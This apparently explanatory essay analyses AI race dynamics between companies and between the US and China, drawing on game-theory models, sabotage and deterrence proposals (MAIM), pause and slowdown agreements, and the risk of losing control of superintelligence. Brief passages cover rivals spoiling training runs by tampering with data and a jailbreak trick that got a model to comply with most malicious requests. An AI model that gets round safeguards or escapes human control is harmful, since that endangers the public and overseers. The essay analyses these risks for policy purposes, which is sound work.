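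AI companies can test one another's released models but have to guess about unreleased ones. A false report that a rival has caught up, such as the claims about Kimi K3 in July, could therefore make companies less careful even when the real lead hasn't changed.

It is uncertain how decisive a small lead in AI would be. A few weeks could matter enormously if the first company to automate its research pulls far ahead, but much less if its discoveries leak quickly. The first case would be the most dangerous kind of race. Developers act on what they believe, so a widespread belief that an intelligence explosion is near could make the race more dangerous even if it is false.

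### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, a team gains nothing by finishing earlier than it has to, so a leader always spends its whole lead on safety. Real companies may instead keep going at full speed no matter how far ahead they are.

The model also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. In reality, a follower can still build a dangerous system a few months after the leader has built a safe one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, the risk went up. Both countries took fewer precautions because each bore the full burden of its own but got only part of the benefit.

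A wide gap could itself be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between countries by Emery-Xu and colleagues, looks at when countries use a new technology before learning to make it safe. It finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up. In the model, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A country that has no hope of catching up safely may be more willing to risk using the technology before it is safe.

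All these models assume that the teams understand the danger. But a company that wrongly thinks its system is safe will skip precautions even if it has no rivals.

### The case for a clear lead

Anthropic's *2028* paper argues for a wide lead over China on practical grounds. Anthropic expects that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would release models sooner and test them less, and governments might avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms.

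It also argues that Chinese companies are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. In a US government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese company leading, but they aren't evidence that a close race makes American companies less careful.

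Even if the United States leads China, American companies are still racing one another, and in the 2013 model only the gap to the nearest rival matters.

Being ahead has not persuaded the US government to relax. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation already cite the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate. President Trump has said both that whoever wins AI wins and that the United States is leading. A longer lead might change this, but officials can always say they need an even longer one.

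Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it for alignment work and then negotiate from strength. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives this view some support, because many countries that were far behind agreed not to build a bomb in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of such bargains, finds that they can prevent a race, but only for some sizes of lead when being ahead is very valuable.

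Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work with China. It seems to require China to let the United States reach superintelligence first, then either accept American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable harm. It also requires the US government to want a safety agreement once it is winning, though a country that is far ahead has less reason to make a bargain, even if it has more to offer.

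### Could seeking a lead provoke sabotage or war?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race generally believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to disarm a nuclear power. If China believes this too, it has strong reasons to stop an American project before it succeeds.

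By their reasoning, a race avoids a serious risk of war only in one of three situations:

- China doesn't realize what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States has no need to race it.
- The United States keeps its progress secret, which would be very hard with such large data centers.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

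The last situation is the most awkward for the argument that a lead buys time for alignment research, because a lead long enough to do that may also frighten the country behind.

Theft creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the American models, the lead disappears, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack the project. A cyberattack or a limited strike might look less dangerous to China than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the countries that were behind regularly started a direct military conflict.

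*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that rivals would use covert sabotage first. Spies could tamper with training data, or hackers could quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data center's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data center. Burying a data center could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders could still damage it. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

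Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff makes AI development safer. If countries expect any bid for dominance to be sabotaged, none will dare to make one, and superintelligence will come later. Alignment researchers would then get more time without anyone having a lead. Hendrycks and colleagues want each country to make clear which projects it would attack, and to put its data centers far from cities.

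But the standoff could easily fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. It cites past sabotage of the Iranian, North Korean and Nazi German nuclear programs, but those targets were much weaker than their attackers or already at war with them. Two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better security could make quiet sabotage impossible and leave missiles as the only threat.

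War over AI alone still seems unlikely while superintelligence is hypothetical. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think this could change if one country saw an intelligence explosion starting in the other. The leading country would also want to pause and work on alignment at that point, so being ahead might be most dangerous during the time it had counted on for that work.

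Even without an attack, seeking a lead can defeat its own purpose by making rivals more hostile. In the earlier example, a three-month lead with hostility at 0.4 gives a 25% chance of disaster. If hostility doubles to 0.8, the leader needs a six-month lead to keep the chance at 25%. With a four-month lead, the chance rises to 50%.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a bitter race could lead officials to accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI, because losing to the other side would seem just as bad. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

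How a country seeks a lead therefore affects how threatened its rivals feel. They have little new reason to feel threatened when it protects a company's models from theft, but a very good reason when it announces a state project to win permanent military superiority. Export controls are somewhere in between, because they slow China directly, however the United States intends to use the extra time.

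### Who would control the winner's AI?

Even if the United States wins the race and its AI does what its developers want, the result could be dangerous at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would also give great domestic power to whoever controls it, and make a coup much easier. Control might rest with one company, one project leader or one part of the government. Racing makes this worse because the project has to move quickly and in secret, with little time for public debate or oversight by Congress.

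Anthropic worries more about China's government reaching powerful AI first, since it could then monitor and repress people without human enforcers. That is a strong reason not to want China's government to dominate AI. But an American monopoly wouldn't necessarily be safe, because the technology would remove the need for human cooperation in the United States too.

The danger of concentrated power is greatest if a lead becomes permanent. A company that uses a six-month lead to make its system safe, and then lets others catch up, doesn't concentrate power for long. But the people who control a decisive advantage may not want to give it up.

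### Should a developer that is behind pause?

A developer that is behind falls further behind if it pauses, and its own models are probably not the most dangerous ones. Its pause can still help by making it easier for the leader to slow down without being overtaken.

Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B and six months ahead of company C. In the 2013 model with hostility at 0.8, the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If B drops out, A's lead over its nearest rival grows from one month to six, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. B's exit gives A far more time for safety than A could easily have gained by itself.

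B's pause helps only if A believes that B won't start again and uses the time for safety. If A carries on at full speed, B has given up its position for little benefit. B may also be the more careful company, in which case pausing would leave development to A and C. B therefore has good reason to offer to pause on the condition that A spends a set amount of time on safety and lets outsiders check.

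A follower that stays in the race can also make it safer by being less hostile to the leader. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams reduce hostility by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. In their model, a follower that would be fairly happy with the leader's success has little reason to cut corners on safety to prevent it.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

If developers slow down together, they can all have time for safety without any of them being ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to this as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race between countries is instead a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes.

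In their illustration, two countries get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, a country can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even poor inspections would give each country enough confidence in the other to hold back.

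The conclusion depends on the numbers, which are invented. If racing while the other country held back were worth 9 points, each country would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. At 11 points, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust by itself wouldn't stop them from racing. So a country that expects superintelligence to bring it dominance without much danger will be hard to persuade not to race.

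The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the clearest sign that many people inside AI companies want an agreement to be possible. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By that evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a rough count reported in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it.

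The letter asks only for the means to slow down later, which made it easier to sign. Nate Soares called it "softpedaling" because it leaves out how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is. The letter is good evidence that employees feel unable to slow down alone, but weak evidence that their companies would accept a slowdown that cost them money.

Companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to immediately set up a joint framework for pacing. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, named antitrust as one of the difficulties. A government rule would largely avoid the problem, since each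 company would be following the law rather than a private agreement.

Neutral guidance backed by the government would help the companies trust one another. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want such guidance so that someone can check that a slowdown is real and hold everyone to the same rules.

An agreement between countries is harder to check. The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in autumn 2026 but have not announced a deal to slow its development. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think only the threat of sabotage would make countries comply.

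Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about checking compliance. Inspections often fail because they reveal military secrets, but a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which are already visible by satellite. They also expect such a project to look different from ordinary commercial AI, but this now seems doubtful because AI research is hard to tell from customer use. Better methods could also reduce the number of chips a secret project needs, so an agreement made soon would be easier to check than one made after several more years of software progress.

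Countries could start cooperating by sharing safety research. Rendall and colleagues note that no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods could similarly make every developer safer, and it doesn't require inspectors. But some methods also make models more useful, so companies may want to keep those to themselves.

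### Would slowing down help China?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States and build a dangerous system anyway. This is a serious objection to a long slowdown by the United States alone. China was only about six to eight months behind on released models in 2026, so a slowdown lasting years would probably use up the whole lead.

This argument is much weaker against a pause shorter than the lead. It also doesn't apply to an agreement that slows both countries, unless China can cheat without the United States noticing.

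Some people reply that China isn't racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in what the Chinese government says or does in public, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one. They also point out that some of the loudest warnings come from technology companies with an interest in avoiding regulation. Anthropic disagrees, noting that the Chinese government has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and is highly motivated to lead. Both could be right, since a country can want the world's best AI industry without rushing to build superintelligence. But a secret Chinese project might leave few public signs, so it would be unwise to plan a long slowdown assuming there isn't one.

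Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might decide whether to hold back. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. On those numbers, it will go ahead. An agreement would change its decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%. Evidence that the risk of losing control was really above 20% would also change the decision, so a country in the lead has reason to find out how dangerous its own system is before deciding that stopping is too risky.
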